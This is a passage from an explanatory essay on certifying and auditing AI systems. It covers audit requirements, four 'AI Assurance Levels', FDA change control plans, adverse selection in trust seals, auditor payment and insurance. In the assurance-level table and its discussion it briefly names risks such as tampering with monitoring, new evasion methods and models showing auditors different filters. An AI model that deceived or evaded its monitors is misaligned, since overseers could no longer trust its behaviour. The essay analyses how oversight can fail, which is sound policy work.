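The researchers count the rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement in reliability, which is also open to question. If 78.7% is an average over all the test pictures, the new network is overconfident, because it is right only 68.2% of the time. An operator who relied on its confidence would trust it too much, whereas the old network's low confidence would at least have given the operator a reason to be careful.

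The study can support the conclusion that one version of the network met its developers' criteria for reliability and fairness on their test pictures. It establishes nothing about the catalogue's other four subjects, including security. Autischer and colleagues had also rated some of these as medium risks but left them out for lack of time. Even high agreement with the pictures' labels would not prove that the system recognises what people feel, since someone can look calm while being afraid.

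The assessment also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act, as the researchers acknowledge. They assessed their own system, so the result is a declaration. The Act treats emotion recognition as a biometric use. Providers of such systems can rely on their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

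The work still improved the system, because the catalogue's questions led the researchers to measure things they had not measured before. A development team could gain as much from such a catalogue even if nobody issued a certificate.

### Should every certifier use the same test?

Owotogbe and colleagues argue that certification schemes should not set fixed thresholds, although the missing explanation for the 60% suggests that they should. They reviewed 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and no requirement met with general disagreement.

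The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, covering outside components. If the bank's agent uses another company's model, the auditor should identify how a change or failure in that model could affect the agent, and state what they could not examine. Under other requirements, auditors must define the claim before choosing a test, and test again after a repair.

Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that schemes should standardise how developers support their claims. Schemes would set rules for defining claims, minimum evidence, disclosing the auditor's access, auditors' competence and reassessment. The test and threshold would depend on the system and its use, and the developer would have to justify both.

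This seems right for a scheme that covers both art installations and medical devices, because a single accuracy threshold would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. But two products could then hold the same certificate after passing tests of very different difficulty. Schemes could reduce this problem by requiring the certificate to include the threshold, the reasons for it and the test result. A common minimum would also be practical within a narrow product category, such as software that reads one type of scan.

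The survey is weaker evidence than the number of ratings suggests. About 81% of the respondents had at most three years' experience of robustness assessment, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. It is also easy to agree that an audit should have good data and clear documentation. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that nobody has tried the requirements in real audits, so it is unknown whether the requirements would help auditors find more faults, or whether two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion about the same system.

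### Four depths of audit

A buyer also needs to know how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The costs are their own rough estimates:

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
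| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the insides of key systems; samples of training records; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

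A higher level means that the auditor's conclusion is more likely to be correct. For example, an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. A level 1 audit might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new types of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but the auditor accepts many of the company's statements without verifying them.

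Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Staffing may also limit progress, as the group estimates that organisations specialising in outside safety assessments of these models employ only a few hundred people to do them.

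They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can be misleading. A developer's public chatbot might have strong safeguards while its own engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or the auditors might test a model with one set of filters before the company switches to another. Such an audit would resemble an audit of management systems, except that the auditors would also test the models and use what they learned about the company to decide which models to test and which statements to doubt.

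The bank could hardly spend $1 million to audit the model inside a single payments agent. The developer could buy one audit and share the conclusions with all its customers, but each bank would still have to assess its own instructions, connections and limits.

### When the certified model changes

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would be suspended until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in behaviour.

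If a supplier replaces its model every four weeks, a certifier that visits once a year will see only every thirteenth version, and no outsider may have tested the twelve in between.

If every change cancelled the certificate, a developer that discovered a security weakness might delay the repair to stay certified. Certifiers therefore have to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. Changing a few words of an agent's instructions may matter more than weeks of extra training.

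The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has the most developed system for handling changes to AI products after authorisation. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

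Consider software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The manufacturer expects clinics to buy a new type of camera, and its plan could work like this:

1. The plan permits retraining on pictures from the new camera, but not adding another disease.
2. The manufacturer collects pictures from clinics that did not supply any training data.
3. The retrained model must detect at least 87% of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy ones. It must also do no worse than the current model on pictures from the old camera.
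4. If it passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells users what has changed.
5. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the current model in use.

The thresholds are invented, but the structure follows the guidance. A change outside the plan, such as also detecting glaucoma, would normally need a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented for the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

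These plans let a manufacturer improve a device without waiting for the FDA each time, while the FDA decides in advance what counts as good enough. However, the manufacturer, rather than the FDA, judges whether each new version meets that standard, so after several updates the model in use may be one that no outsider has tested.

Repeated attempts can also weaken the test. Suppose a retrained model that falls just short of the requirement has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such models on independent sets of test pictures, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If it reuses the same pictures, it may gradually fit its models to them. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts, keeps the test pictures from the people who train the model, and requires new pictures periodically.

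The bank could use a similar plan if it controlled when a new model entered its agent. It would keep the old version running until the new one had passed. The bank can't do this if the supplier can replace the model without notice. The plan would also cover only faults the bank can measure, such as wrong account numbers.

### Can a certificate make a buyer worse informed?

Certified products can be less trustworthy, as a group, than uncertified ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) found this for websites. It used a separate company's safety ratings to compare sites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with sites that did not. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

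Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The seal did not make these sites worse, but dubious sites had the most to gain from it, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

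The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI agents, of which 900 are sound and 100 are not. Companies with sound agents can rely on their reputation, so only 20% of them apply for a certificate. Of those with unsound agents, 60% apply. A lax certifier passes everyone, while a strict one passes 90% of the sound agents and 10% of the unsound ones:

| | Lax certifier | Strict certifier |
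|---|---|---|
| Unsound among certified agents | 60 of 240 (25%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) |
| Unsound among uncertified agents | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 94 of 832 (11.3%) |

The buyer sees only a logo, whether the certifier is lax or strict. Preferring certified agents makes the buyer nearly five times as likely to choose an unsound one with the lax certifier, but cuts that risk by two thirds with the strict one.

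Edelman's findings about websites may not apply to AI agents, because companies may seek AI certificates for other reasons, such as a large customer's demand. If every supplier has to apply, adverse selection disappears, but buyers still learn nothing from a lax certificate. To repeat Edelman's comparison for AI, researchers would need failure records for certified and uncertified products, which companies have little reason to publish. Until someone collects those records, buyers can judge a scheme's strictness better from its test conditions and the share of applicants it rejects than from its name. A certifier that rejects no one may be lax, or it may prepare its clients very well.

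### Who should pay the auditor?

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, a certifier known for refusing certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors of AI models have another reason to be lenient, because they may need the developer's permission to examine its next model.

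Certifiers have rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. The British Standards Institution, for example, says it will not provide both consultancy and certification to the same client where their interests may conflict. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release, advertises a complete route from a first assessment and gap analysis to certification by TÜV Austria, sold by TRUSTIFAI, which TÜV Austria partly owns. A gap analysis that only lists shortcomings need not cause a conflict. But a buyer can reasonably ask who did each job, because anyone who advised a developer on repairs and then judged those repairs would be assessing their own advice.

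An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the benefit. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI agent whose replies vary, though a second laboratory could rerun a sample of the tests.

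Brundage and colleagues discuss paying for AI audits through regulator-run funds, industry levies, insurers or business customers. Their third level would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. They do not recommend one arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best. Under a levy, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly, but someone would still have to decide how much auditing to buy, and small developers might end up paying for audits of large ones.

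### Better auditors

The British government has concentrated on the quality of the people who provide AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it values at about £1 billion. It finds the quality of their services unclear. Some organisations certify individuals' competence in AI assurance, but none of them is accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

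The roadmap considers three remedies. Professional certification or registration would show that individual auditors have the necessary skills. Process certification would cover a particular method, such as a test for bias. Accreditation would confirm the competence of whole firms. The department prefers to begin with individuals. It planned to bring together interested organisations to develop the profession and a framework of the skills it needs. It worries that certifying methods now could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to adopt better methods later. Accreditation requires standards that are still scarce.

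The government published the roadmap in September 2025 under Keir Starmer, and the government website now marks it as a policy of the 2024 to 2026 administration. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products. Its remedy could still help with faults that a trained auditor should recognise, such as test sets that are too small. It would do less about conflicts of interest, because even a well-qualified auditor needs clients. Auditors also cannot judge what a company refuses to show them. The roadmap lists poor access to information as a barrier and proposes guidelines and secure testing environments, but guidelines cannot compel a company to share its training data.

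### What insurers could add

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments. If an insurer has to pay when the bank's agent sends money to the wrong account, a lenient audit costs the insurer money. This is the idea behind AIUC, which combines a standard, audits and insurance. Brundage and colleagues also describe insurers as natural customers for auditors, though two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC and so have a stake in the idea.

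Buyers could learn more from insurance than from a certificate. If an insurer charged £10,000 to cover one agent and £40,000 to cover another for the same work, the difference would suggest that it considered the second riskier. Insurers also learn about failures from claims, whereas a certifier may never hear about a failure unless the scheme requires companies to report it.

The idea works best for frequent, moderate losses. Insurers have little history to use in pricing rare failures of AI agents, and past claims may be a poor guide to a new model's failures. Failures can also happen together. If 100 banks use the same model and each has £10 million of cover, one successful attack could produce claims of £1 billion in a day. Insurers may exclude such events, and then they have no reason to pay for audits that look for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on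 insurers' requests for exclusions, so that companies know what their policies cover.

If a failure could cause £500 million of harm and the policy pays at most £10 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care about the other £490 million. Members of the public who suffer the harm may have no contract with the insurer or the company it insures. If the firm that writes the standard and sells the policies passes the losses on to other insurers, it may earn more from issuing certificates than it would lose from issuing them too easily. A buyer should therefore ask who bears the loss, up to what amount, and which failures the policy excludes.
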